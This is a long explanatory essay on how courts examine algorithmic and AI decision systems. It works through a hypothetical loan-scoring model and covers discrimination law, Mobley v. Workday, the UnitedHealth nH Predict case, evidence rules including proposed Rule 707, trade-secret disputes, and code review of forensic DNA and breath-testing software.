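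Now suppose the lender becomes more cautious and refuses anyone who scores 30 or more. The same applicant still scores 60.

| Change to the applicant's file | Score | Cut-off of 50 | Cut-off of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Refused | Refused |
| Adequate income | 40 | Loan | Refused |
| Long credit history | 20 | Loan | Loan |
| Different postcode | 30 | Loan | Refused |
| Adequate income and different postcode | 10 | Loan | Loan |

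The postcode is no longer a but-for cause of the refusal, even though it supplied up to half the score (up to half, because those 30 points also require a short history). Low income is not a but-for cause either. Each is enough for a refusal when combined with the short history, so the applicant would still be refused if only one of them were removed.

This matters even if the lender discriminated on purpose. If managers had added the postcode points by hand to keep out an ethnic minority, the applicant might sue under Section 1981, a federal law dating from 1866 that gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court held that such a claimant must prove that race was a but-for cause. The lender would reply that it would have refused this applicant anyway, and the applicant's score would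 bear that out. A neighbour with an adequate income, a short history and the same postcode scores 40, but would score 10 elsewhere. That neighbour can prove but-for causation from the same 30 points. The first applicant might still argue that the law protects a fair process as well as a fair result, a question that *Comcast* left open.

US employment law has a more forgiving standard for some traits. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has allowed a claimant to win by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor in the decision, even if other factors also motivated it. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision without considering that trait, it avoids damages and an order to hire the claimant. The court can still declare that the employer broke the law, forbid it to continue and award lawyers' fees. For age claims, however,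 the Supreme Court required but-for causation in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009).

If an employer screened job applicants with the loan formula, evidence that the postcode's 30 points went into the score would support a finding that the postcode was a motivating factor. Rerunning the model with another postcode would show whether the employer could use the same-decision defence. Title VII does not specify how many points amount to a motivating factor, and Congress had human motives in mind, so a court may not treat a share of a score as a motive. The rerun seems more straightforward, although experts can disagree about which changes to the file make a fair comparison.

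Neither standard removes the need to prove intent. A faithful account of the loan formula shows that the postcode lowered the applicant's score by 30 points, but if that penalty came from a fitting procedure alone, the formula does not show that anybody intended it. Emails showing that managers noticed the effect on a minority and kept the postcode for that reason would be much stronger evidence of intent. A model that openly uses the protected trait is an exception. In *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an explicitly discriminatory policy counts as disparate treatment whatever the motive behind it, so a list of the model's inputs may be all the claimant needs.

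### Disparate impact and *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the recruitment software company Workday and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because, according to the National Law Review, he had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. His disparate impact claims survived because they do not require intent.

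According to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), a claimant must show a significant disparate impact on a protected group, identify the specific practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the impact. The model's decisions can establish the disparity without anyone examining how the model works. Suppose the eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, and the postcode group includes all the ethnic minority applicants and nobody else. With the cut-off at 30, the lender refuses half of the minority applicants and a quarter of the others. A list of decisions with each applicant's ethnicity would reveal this, but the formula alone would not, because it contains no information about who lives where.

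Identifying the practice was harder for Mobley. Judge Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024, partly because one man's rejections did not show a broad disparity. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), she also found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" was discriminatory. The amended complaint succeeded in July 2024 without any explanation of the software. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the judge relied on the number of rejections, their timing (some came within an hour of the application, or outside business hours), and the allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data. These allegations were enough at that stage, when courts assume the facts alleged are true, but Mobley still has to prove them.

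In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday objected that it "does not offer 'employment recommendations'", so nobody could have been denied one. The judge pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that Mobley's theory concerned the software's participation in decisions, which covers more than automatic rejection.

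The case has since grown, and by June 2026 it included claims about race, sex, age and disability. The judge let claims under California law proceed, along with an allegation that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact a lower priority (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), so the government is less likely to bring such cases itself, but private claimants can still sue.

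The claimants' biggest difficulty has been getting data. They asked for two things that could have shown whether the tools disadvantaged particular groups, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both.

The claimants first wanted Workday's own bias tests, including the data, code and results. They argued that attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers, not facts or engineers' code. According to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* by Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers, Workday won because its lawyers had chosen the test data so they could give legal advice, and had never sent the results to a regulator. The judge accepted that privilege does not cover raw data, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Judge Lin left that decision in place in June.

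The other request was for applicants' records. Workday's contract provides that each customer owns its content (CDF Labor Law, 2026), and the magistrate judge held that Workday did not control the records in the sense that the discovery rules require. The claimants had also subpoenaed customers, but some replied that the claimants should ask Workday, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. The magistrate judge encouraged the parties to resolve this together. Without records of the applicants and their outcomes, an outsider could know every weight in Workday's models and still be unable to prove a disparity.

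In September 2026, the claimants asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports their argument that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce old biases. They also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have indicated his race. Workday disputes the point about training and denies wrongdoing. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare listed qualifications with the employer's requirements and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". That would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it is a weak answer to a claim of disparate impact, because the loan formula doesn't identify anyone's ethnicity either.

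Workday's reply of 10 November raised a more basic problem, namely whether its AI scored these people at all. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments, none of which the court has ruled on:

- For the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim, there is "no evidence" that an AI feature scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
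- Claimants describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not.
- The claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Two different companies built the three challenged features, each customer configures them, and the customers' own recruiters decide whom to reject.

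The argument about whether the tools ran at all is serious. An applicant whom no AI feature processed cannot have lost a job because of one, and only logs, not analysis of the model, can show whether a feature ran. The comparison between employers is much less persuasive, because most applicants are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. The claimants cite testimony that Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, fewer than eight for every hundred applications. A useful comparison would compare rejection rates by age at employers with the feature on and off, but the claimants have been unable to get the age data this requires. Judge Lin will hear both sides' motions on 9 March 2027.

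If the claimants prove a disparity, the defendant can try to justify the practice. Under Title VII, it must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and the claimant can respond with a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose. Under the age law, the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Knowing how the model works internally becomes much more useful at this stage. In the loan example, if the lender dropped the 30 points for short history and postcode, it would refuse a quarter of each group and the disparity would vanish. A claimant who knows about those points can propose dropping them, and repayment records would show whether the change would have cost the lender money. Title VII also lets a claimant challenge a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated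 for analysis, which should help against a model with thousands of entangled weights.

### Breach of contract and the nH Predict order

In a contract claim, the claimant has to prove a binding promise, a breach and a resulting loss. The policyholders suing UnitedHealth say that nH Predict made decisions the company had promised to leave to physicians. If that is true, the company broke its promise regardless of how good the model's predictions were.

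A magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota made that distinction in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), in a 9 March order on what the insurer had to disclose. She ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and to name the people who developed it. She refused the claimants the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines the model is based on, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim.

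Much of what she did order concerns people. UnitedHealth must produce its nursing-home claims policies back to 2017, two years before it began using the model, so that the claimants can see what changed. It must also produce performance reviews and disciplinary records for staff who recommend post-acute care, its projected savings on that care, and its internal AI review board's documents on nH Predict. These records could show whether a physician who disagreed with the model was free to say so. The order also cites a US Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it adopted the model. The rise suggests that something changed in 2019, but physicians applying a stricter policy could also have caused it.

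Refusing the source code seems right for this promise, but a different promise would need different evidence. If the lender in the loan example had promised that a loan officer would decide every application, the applicant would want to know how often officers overruled the score, and the formula would hardly matter. If the lender had promised never to consider postcodes, the formula would be enough to show whether it had kept its promise.

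The magistrate judge deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026), the policyholders have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue as a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Negligence and product defects

A negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm. Sometimes the model's output alone is nearly enough to prove this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal didn't need to find out why the chatbot produced that answer, because the customer had a screenshot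 of it and another page of the same website stated the opposite.

Claims over physical accidents usually require more. Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell think opacity, the difficulty of working out how and why a complex system made its decision, will hinder tort claims of every kind. They propose combining expert evidence, legal argument, court procedure and technical methods of explanation.

A useful explanation can connect a human choice to a system's failure without accounting for every weight. Logs and design records did this after an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, so it failed to predict her path correctly.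 Uber's designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Herzberg's family settled with Uber, so no court ruled on negligence.

Negligence also requires a different test of but-for causation. In a discrimination case, an expert can change an input and rerun the model. A negligence claimant must show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm, so the comparison is with the system a careful developer would have built. Making that comparison may require retraining the model or adding a safeguard, and the parties can argue at length about what the improved system would have done.

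Tort law has a rule for cases like the lowered cut-off, where each of two factors hides the other's effect. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts generally treat both as causes. Similarly, when the cut-off is 30, either low income or postcode alone would be enough to produce the same decision. But a court hearing a discrimination claim would not necessarily apply the tort rule.

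A claimant who alleges a product defect does not always have to prove carelessness. For a defective design, many American states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, while others ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. Crash tests and an alternative design may therefore prove more than a description of the model's internal workings. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, let courts presume a defect in some cases where proving it is excessively difficult.

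### Whose knowledge counts when a program acts?

Some claims depend on what a party knew, but a program has no knowledge in the legal sense. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) describes how Singapore's courts dealt with this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. An oversight by Quoine disrupted its own trading program, and B2C2's software then sold at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake. This defence depended on whether B2C2 knew that a trader would have agreed to such a price only by mistake.

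Because no human at B2C2 had made the trades, the trial judge looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. B2C2 explained that the extreme price was a fail-safe, meant to keep the program running and limit the company's risk in unusual conditions. The judge accepted this, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2020. The explanation that mattered was a person's reason for writing a line of code. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable and honest trader would have seen that something had gone fundamentally wrong, which a court could largely answer from market prices.

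The trial judge was dealing with programs that "do and only do what they have been programmed to do". A learned model fits that description badly. The programmer who wrote the lender's fitting code could truthfully testify that they had never heard of the postcode group. If only the programmer's knowledge counted, the lender would be treated as knowing nothing about the pattern that supplied half the score. It makes more sense to ask what the lender's staff later learned from tests, complaints and results, and whether they kept using the model anyway.

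Evidence of that kind may be hard to obtain. In *Mobley*, the magistrate judge ordered Workday to produce its reports to federal agencies on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring and the reports bear on what it knew about possible disparities. The bias tests, which might show much more directly what Workday knew, remain privileged. Houston Harbaugh warns other defendants, however, that a company that cites favourable test results in its defence risks having to hand over the data behind them.

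## How does an explanation get into evidence, and how does the other side test it?

How hard it is to get an explanation before the court depends on what the evidence is supposed to prove. Suppose the lender in the loan example offers the applicant's score of 60 to show that the applicant would probably have defaulted. The lender is using the model's output as proof of a fact about the world, so the score is worth hearing only if people who score 60 tend to default. Now suppose the lender calls an expert to testify that low income and a short credit history produced the score. The expert is explaining the output, and repayment records can neither confirm nor refute that explanation because it is a claim about the model.

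Evidence that a model is reliable does little to show that an explanation of it is accurate. A lender's expert can give a false account of a model that predicts defaults very well, or an accurate account of a useless one. A party may also offer the score only to show what happened, for instance that the refusal came from the model and not from a loan officer. A log and a witness who can vouch for it are usually enough for that, however inaccurate the score was.

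The applicant can get the lender's refusal letter into evidence more easily than the lender can. Under the federal hearsay rules, the applicant can use the letter against the lender without showing that it is true, and may well want to prove it false. To use its own letter as proof of its reasons, the lender generally needs a hearsay exception, such as the one for routine business records, and a judge can refuse the exception if the record looks untrustworthy. A lender that wants a court to believe a contested explanation will normally need an expert.

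### What an expert has to show

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a qualified expert to testify if the party calling the expert shows that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- (c) the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods
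- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

The words "more likely than not" date from 2023. Many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) by Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

To assess reliability, judges can consider five factors that the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's screening duty to all technical experts and stressed that the factors are flexible. The Court wrote the factors with scientific theories in mind, but an opponent can turn each one into a question about an explanation method.

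| *Daubert* factor | What to ask about an explanation method |
|---|---|
| Testing | Can someone compare what the explanation predicts with what the model does? |
| Peer review | Have other researchers examined the method on models of this kind? |
| Known error rate | How often is the explanation wrong, and about whom? |
| Controlling standards | Who or what fixes the settings that the expert could otherwise choose? |
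| General acceptance | Do specialists accept the method as a true account of a model, or only as an aid to finding faults? |

The error rate is the easiest of these to abuse. Suppose the lender's expert sums up the loan model with the rule that the lender refuses anyone with a low income and a short history. With the cut-off at 50, the rule is right about seven of the eight kinds of applicant. It is wrong only about those with a low income, a short history and a different postcode, who score 30 and get the loan. One error in eight is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that the lender refuses nobody would have the same error rate. The expert's rule is also wrong about one of the two kinds of applicant it would refuse, and that is the kind that shows the postcode's effect. A judge should therefore want the error rate on the disputed point for applicants like the claimant, rather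 than an average over everybody.

The factor on standards raises a different problem, which is how the expert chooses a method. The removal test and the keep-only test rank the lender's possible letters differently, and so do the two comparisons that Regulation B allows. An expert who is free to choose among such methods after seeing the results selects a reliable calculation by an unreliable procedure. It would help if the expert had fixed the method in advance or reported the results of all the usual ones.

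*Daubert* also requires testimony to fit the dispute. The Court's example was the phases of the moon, which can help show whether a certain night was dark but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless there is support for a link between the two. Similarly, a chart of the inputs that matter most across all borrowers may be scientifically sound but not help a court decide why the lender refused one of them.

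Some states, including New York and Illinois, still follow *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court rejected an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a method must be generally accepted in the relevant field, so the court's choice of field matters. In *State v. Puloka*, a 2024 Washington murder case, the defence offered a phone video that an expert had sharpened with AI software. The judge excluded it because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique, regardless of whether film-makers had. An explanation method that machine-learning engineers use every day could also be excluded if the court decided that the relevant specialists were people who audit models for discrimination, and they had not accepted it.

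In New York's *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a trust, an expert had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot but could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked. The judge entered the same question into Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that a court should hold a *Frye* hearing on it.

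Both rulings concerned outputs. An expert who explains a model with SHAP or LIME, two widely used feature attribution programs, has to defend a different kind of claim. The closest familiar comparison is probably multiple regression. In pay discrimination cases, experts have for decades fitted an equation to an employer's past decisions to estimate the effect of race or sex. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court held that leaving some relevant factors out of a regression normally weakens it as evidence but does not make it inadmissible, although some regressions are too incomplete to be admissible.

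A party defending an imperfect attribution will probably cite *Bazemore*. Courts had to accept estimates of why a manager made a decision because nobody can rerun that decision with one fact changed. An expert with access to the loan model can rerun it in a second. That makes an approximation harder to excuse, and a judge might reasonably ask why the expert did not check the attribution against the model.

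### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so a party can try to avoid it by not calling one. Furman's example is facial recognition results that come in through someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin goes further and argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. A technician can certify that a printout came from a certain system, but this shows only that the printout is authentic, not that it is correct.

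In August 2025, Furman's committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The proposal required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to satisfy the four requirements of Rule 702 if that rule would have applied to a witness giving the same opinion. It exempted "simple scientific instruments" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, hearing papers, 2026).

Commenters disagreed about whether the proposal was needed. According to the law firm Proskauer, the US Department of Justice thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. A few other commenters also saw no present problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington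 Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, pointed out that the term literally covers a computer printout.

Critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose suggestions seem to have influenced the committee, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's argument is stronger, because if Rule 702 really does not cover testimony from a witness who only ran the machine, a rule that imposes the same requirements can only make it harder to do without an expert.

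The committee revised its draft in response. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, requires a party to give notice before using such evidence, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof. The accompanying note suggests what judges should check:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
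- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access to the system
- whether the opponent has learned as much about how and why it works as a human expert would have had to disclose

Under the draft note, if nobody can explain a system's results, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But an expert can overcome the problem by describing how the developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes.

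This seems a sensible rule for outputs, but it would be a mistake to apply it to explanations. A court that wants to know whether two fingerprints match can rely on a good record of correct matches, much as doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism they don't fully understand. But a low default rate among the people a lender accepted is no evidence that postcodes played no part in a refusal, so the lender could not answer a discrimination claim with its accuracy figures.

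It is also unclear whether the revised draft would cover an explanation computed by a program. The draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A loan model plainly fits that definition, but a separate program that divides the model's score among its inputs arguably does not, even though the original phrase "machine-generated" would have covered it. A lender could argue that its automatically generated list of reasons falls outside the new rule. The applicant could reply that the list comes from an AI system taken as a whole, or that no lay witness can vouch for it.

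On 7 May 2026, the committee decided to consult technical experts in the autumn and not to send the revised draft out for comment. Furman reported the decision to the parent committee before its June meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), published a week after the decision, estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

The autumn agenda included whether the country needs the rule at all, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the committee met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes. Bellin, whose article appeared online that month, wrote that the proposal had not survived public comment. That goes further than the committee's own account in May, but Law360's *Judiciary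 Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* also describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. For now, an opponent who wants to exclude AI output offered without an expert has to argue from the existing rules.

### Disclosure, depositions and cross-examination

The other side can still challenge expert testimony after a court admits it under Rule 702. *Daubert* named cross-examination and contrary evidence as the traditional ways to attack shaky but admissible testimony. Both work only if the opponent has enough information to use them, so much of the contest takes place before trial.

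In a federal civil case, an expert whom a party has hired to testify must give the other side a written report containing every opinion the expert will offer, the reasons for it, and the facts or data the expert considered. The opponent can then question the expert under oath before trial, in a deposition normally limited to seven hours. A party can also require the company to choose someone to testify on its behalf about listed topics, such as how it picked the cut-off. The party can request documents and data, ask to test or sample them, and go to the judge if the company refuses.

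These rules leave a gap that is unusually easy to exploit with explanation methods. Federal rules generally shield the work of an expert whom a party consults but does not call. The lender's lawyers could pay one expert to run ten methods, withhold the nine unfavorable results, and hire another expert to present the tenth. The second expert could truthfully swear to having used only one method. Bordt and colleagues' warning about adversarial settings applies here even if everyone follows the rules. The applicant's best protection is to have an expert run the other methods, which requires access to the model or at least a way to submit inputs and see scores.

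With that access, cross-examination can be short. Suppose the lender's expert testifies that income and credit history caused the refusal. The applicant's lawyer asks what would happen to the same file with a different postcode, and the expert has to answer that the applicant would get the loan. A careful lawyer would also ask whether the expert tested the version of the model that made the decision, who chose the method, and whether they chose it before seeing its results. The lender's lawyer can ask the applicant's expert the same kind of question, and that expert will have to agree that an adequate income would also have secured the loan. A jury might then give the postcode less weight, though it would still be relevant.

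Nobody can cross-examine a model. The draft note to Rule 707 treats this as a drawback when AI output is admitted without a live expert. It suggests that opponents challenge the output with reports, data, expert testimony and the system's own inconsistent results, and proposes telling juries not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. In one respect a model is easier to test than a human witness, because it can be given the same case a thousand times with small changes, and its earlier answers won't affect later ones. But the opponent can do this only if the company has kept the model and a judge orders access.

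### Trade secrets

Companies often resist such orders by claiming trade secrecy. Federal courts recognise no absolute privilege for trade secrets, as the Supreme Court noted in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979). Typically, the company must first show that the material is secret and that disclosure could harm it. The other side must then show that the material is relevant and needed, and the judge weighs that need against the harm. California's evidence code creates a privilege, but not where it would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice.

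Judges usually compromise by ordering disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Lawyers and outside experts might examine it on a computer with no internet connection, while the company's competitors, and often the claimant, never see it. In the loan example, the applicant's expert could learn about the 30 points but be forbidden to tell the applicant until the evidence came out in court.

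A protective order protects the company but somewhat reduces the quality of the evidence. The expert usually cannot publish findings about the model or ask colleagues to check the analysis, so a method that has only been used on the company's models under such orders will have had little peer review. Judges applying *Daubert* should keep in mind that secrecy may be why nobody has criticised the method.

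Code disclosure is routine in patent cases, but criminal defendants have often had to fight for the code behind the evidence against them. The federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, has standing rules requiring a company accused of patent infringement to produce source code or other documents sufficient to show how the product works. Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) argues that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases at all, because protective orders are enough to protect developers.

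The difference arises partly because a patent claim is about how the product works, so the code is clearly relevant, and the company holding the code is a party to the case. A criminal defendant usually needs material from an outside vendor, under narrower disclosure rules, and must explain what the code might reveal before seeing it. These obstacles help explain why defendants lose more often, but they don't justify that outcome. The secret is no more valuable in a criminal case, and a defendant is less likely than a rival manufacturer to exploit it. Some courts have agreed, including the New Jersey appeals court that ordered access to DNA-analysis software in *State v. Pickett* (2021). In *Flores v. Stanford*, a civil suit over parole, a federal court in New York ordered COMPAS's developer to disclose material about its model.

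### Experts who work for the judge

Courts in continental Europe rely much less on rival experts. In Germany, France and Austria, the judge usually appoints the expert, defines the task and weighs the report freely together with the other evidence. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien followed this practice when it appointed a professor in CK's case. These countries have no close equivalent of a *Daubert* hearing, since judges rather than lay juries decide most civil cases there.

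The parties can still respond to the court's expert. In Germany, they can question the expert at a hearing and submit reports by their own experts. Such a report counts as part of the party's argument rather than as expert evidence, but the judge must deal with serious contradictions between it and the court expert's report. In France, the parties send the expert written observations while the expert is still working, and the expert must consider them.

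European human rights law sets a minimum for how far a party must be able to challenge expert evidence. In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), a couple blamed a hospital for their daughter's death, and a court-appointed expert interviewed the medical staff without them. The European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair because the expert's report was likely to dominate the court's view of a technical matter, and the parents could not comment effectively once the expert had finished. The same reasoning would count against a court-appointed expert examining a credit model with the lender's engineers but without the applicant.

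A neutral expert has no client to please and so no incentive to choose the most convenient method, but the methods still give different results. If the court's expert prefers the removal test, the report on the loan model will rank income and short history first, and no rival expert of equal standing will report the keep-only result. German parties also have less power than American ones to compel disclosure, so a private expert may have little to analyse. American judges can appoint experts too, under Rule 706, but rarely do. In a dispute over a model, a judge could instruct such an expert to run each side's preferred method and report both results, and both parties would keep their right to cross-examine.

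## What does the source code show?

Source code is the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. If people wrote the rules a program follows, the code contains all of them, including any that its maker did not disclose. An expert who reads the code may find mistakes and learn whether the program works as its maker describes, how it handles awkward data, and how it turns a number into a result. Some of the clearest American examples come from criminal cases about forensic software, whose methods people designed step by step.

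### A hidden rule in New York's DNA software

Between 2011 and 2017, New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool in about 1,350 criminal investigations. For samples containing several people's DNA, the program calculated a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect had contributed to the sample, divided by the probability if the suspect had not. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed. The program calculated a ratio for each of 15 locations in the genome and multiplied the 15 ratios together.

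For years the laboratory refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a protective order. A federal judge ordered disclosure in 2016, and the experts found a function that the laboratory had never mentioned. If the frequencies of the DNA variants detected at a location added up to 97% or more in any of four reference populations, the program dropped that location from the calculation without telling the user. A suspect who had none of those variants would lose evidence of innocence. The laboratory had apparently added the function in 2011, after the validation study that led to the program's official approval.

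Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the effect by running the program with the function switched on and off. The function dropped data from 104 of the 439 mixtures in the laboratory's validation study. The researchers then compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it, making 28,000 comparisons. Switching the function on changed five results from correctly pointing away from a person to wrongly pointing towards them, and changed four in the opposite direction.

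The team included defence lawyers and an expert who testifies for defendants, but it found no sign that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage anyone. In *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020), some of whom develop a rival program called STRmix, tested a near copy of the model on three-person mixtures. On average, dropping a location helped the suspect if six variants had appeared there and hurt the suspect if five had.

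The function therefore had little effect on the program's overall accuracy. The laboratory's assistant director swore in 2017 that it had not affected the methodology and so had not needed to be reported. But witnesses had described a different method under oath, and a defendant had no way of knowing that the program had dropped helpful data. Anyone reading the code could see the change in a single function, but it would barely alter an error rate averaged over thousands of comparisons.

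### What reviewers found and missed in a breath test

Twenty New Jersey drivers accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine made by Draeger. Draeger at first refused to disclose its code, so the judge hearing the evidence had to rely on black-box testing, which means giving the machine samples of known alcohol content and checking its readings without looking inside. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey acknowledged the "rather considerable force" of the argument that if a machine reads known samples correctly, it hardly matters how. But because the drivers' constitutional rights were at stake, the court had two independent organisations examine the code once Draeger had joined the case.

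The review found one error that could change a result, and Draeger's own expert identified it. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, with infrared light and with a fuel cell, and requires a third breath if the readings from the first two are too far apart. That makes six readings, but the programmer had reserved memory for only four, so the machine could leave out the lowest reading and report the next lowest. Under New Jersey law, a high enough reading is sufficient to convict, so the code that selects which reading to report can decide a case. The printout still listed all six readings correctly, so the court allowed prosecutors to use such tests after recalculating the result with a formula.

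The independent reviewers also missed another feature, an adjustment for fuel cells reading low as they age. The program raised the fuel cell's reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. The court learned of this only because Draeger's programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony. The adjustment undercut Draeger's claim that the two measurements were independent, but the court accepted the adjustment, partly because the machine still measured known samples accurately. A defence expert also counted thousands of programming errors, which the court regarded as matters of style or theory.

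The court held that the Alcotest was reliable once the state made certain corrections. In 2013, drivers claimed that the state had never revised the software as ordered, and the court upheld the test again, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). The case supports both code review and testing. Tests on known samples had not exposed the memory error, which appears only when a third breath is needed. But the tests did reassure the court about an adjustment that two sets of code reviewers had overlooked.

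### Do validation studies make code review unnecessary?

Makers of forensic software often argue that validation studies can show a program is reliable without disclosure of its source code. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, prosecutors used the program TrueAllele to link Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting. The DNA samples were too small or too mixed for traditional analysis. Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company that makes TrueAllele, testified for the prosecution and opposed disclosure of the code. He cited more than thirty validation studies and said that anyone could test the program online. He also estimated that reading its 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

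Eighteen other courts had refused similar requests. A Pennsylvania appeals court, the first to consider the question, reasoned in 2012 that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code. The prosecution added that the guidelines for validating such software require testing and don't cover reading code.

The Appellate Division ordered disclosure anyway, under a protective order, for a hearing on whether the relevant scientists generally accept the program. It gave several reasons:

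- Computer scientists were among the relevant scientists, and none of the studies had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method.
- Perlin had written six of the seven studies published in peer-reviewed journals and advised on the other. Other courts had relied heavily on his evidence and then on one another, which the judges called a "house of cards".
- A breath test can be compared with a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with.

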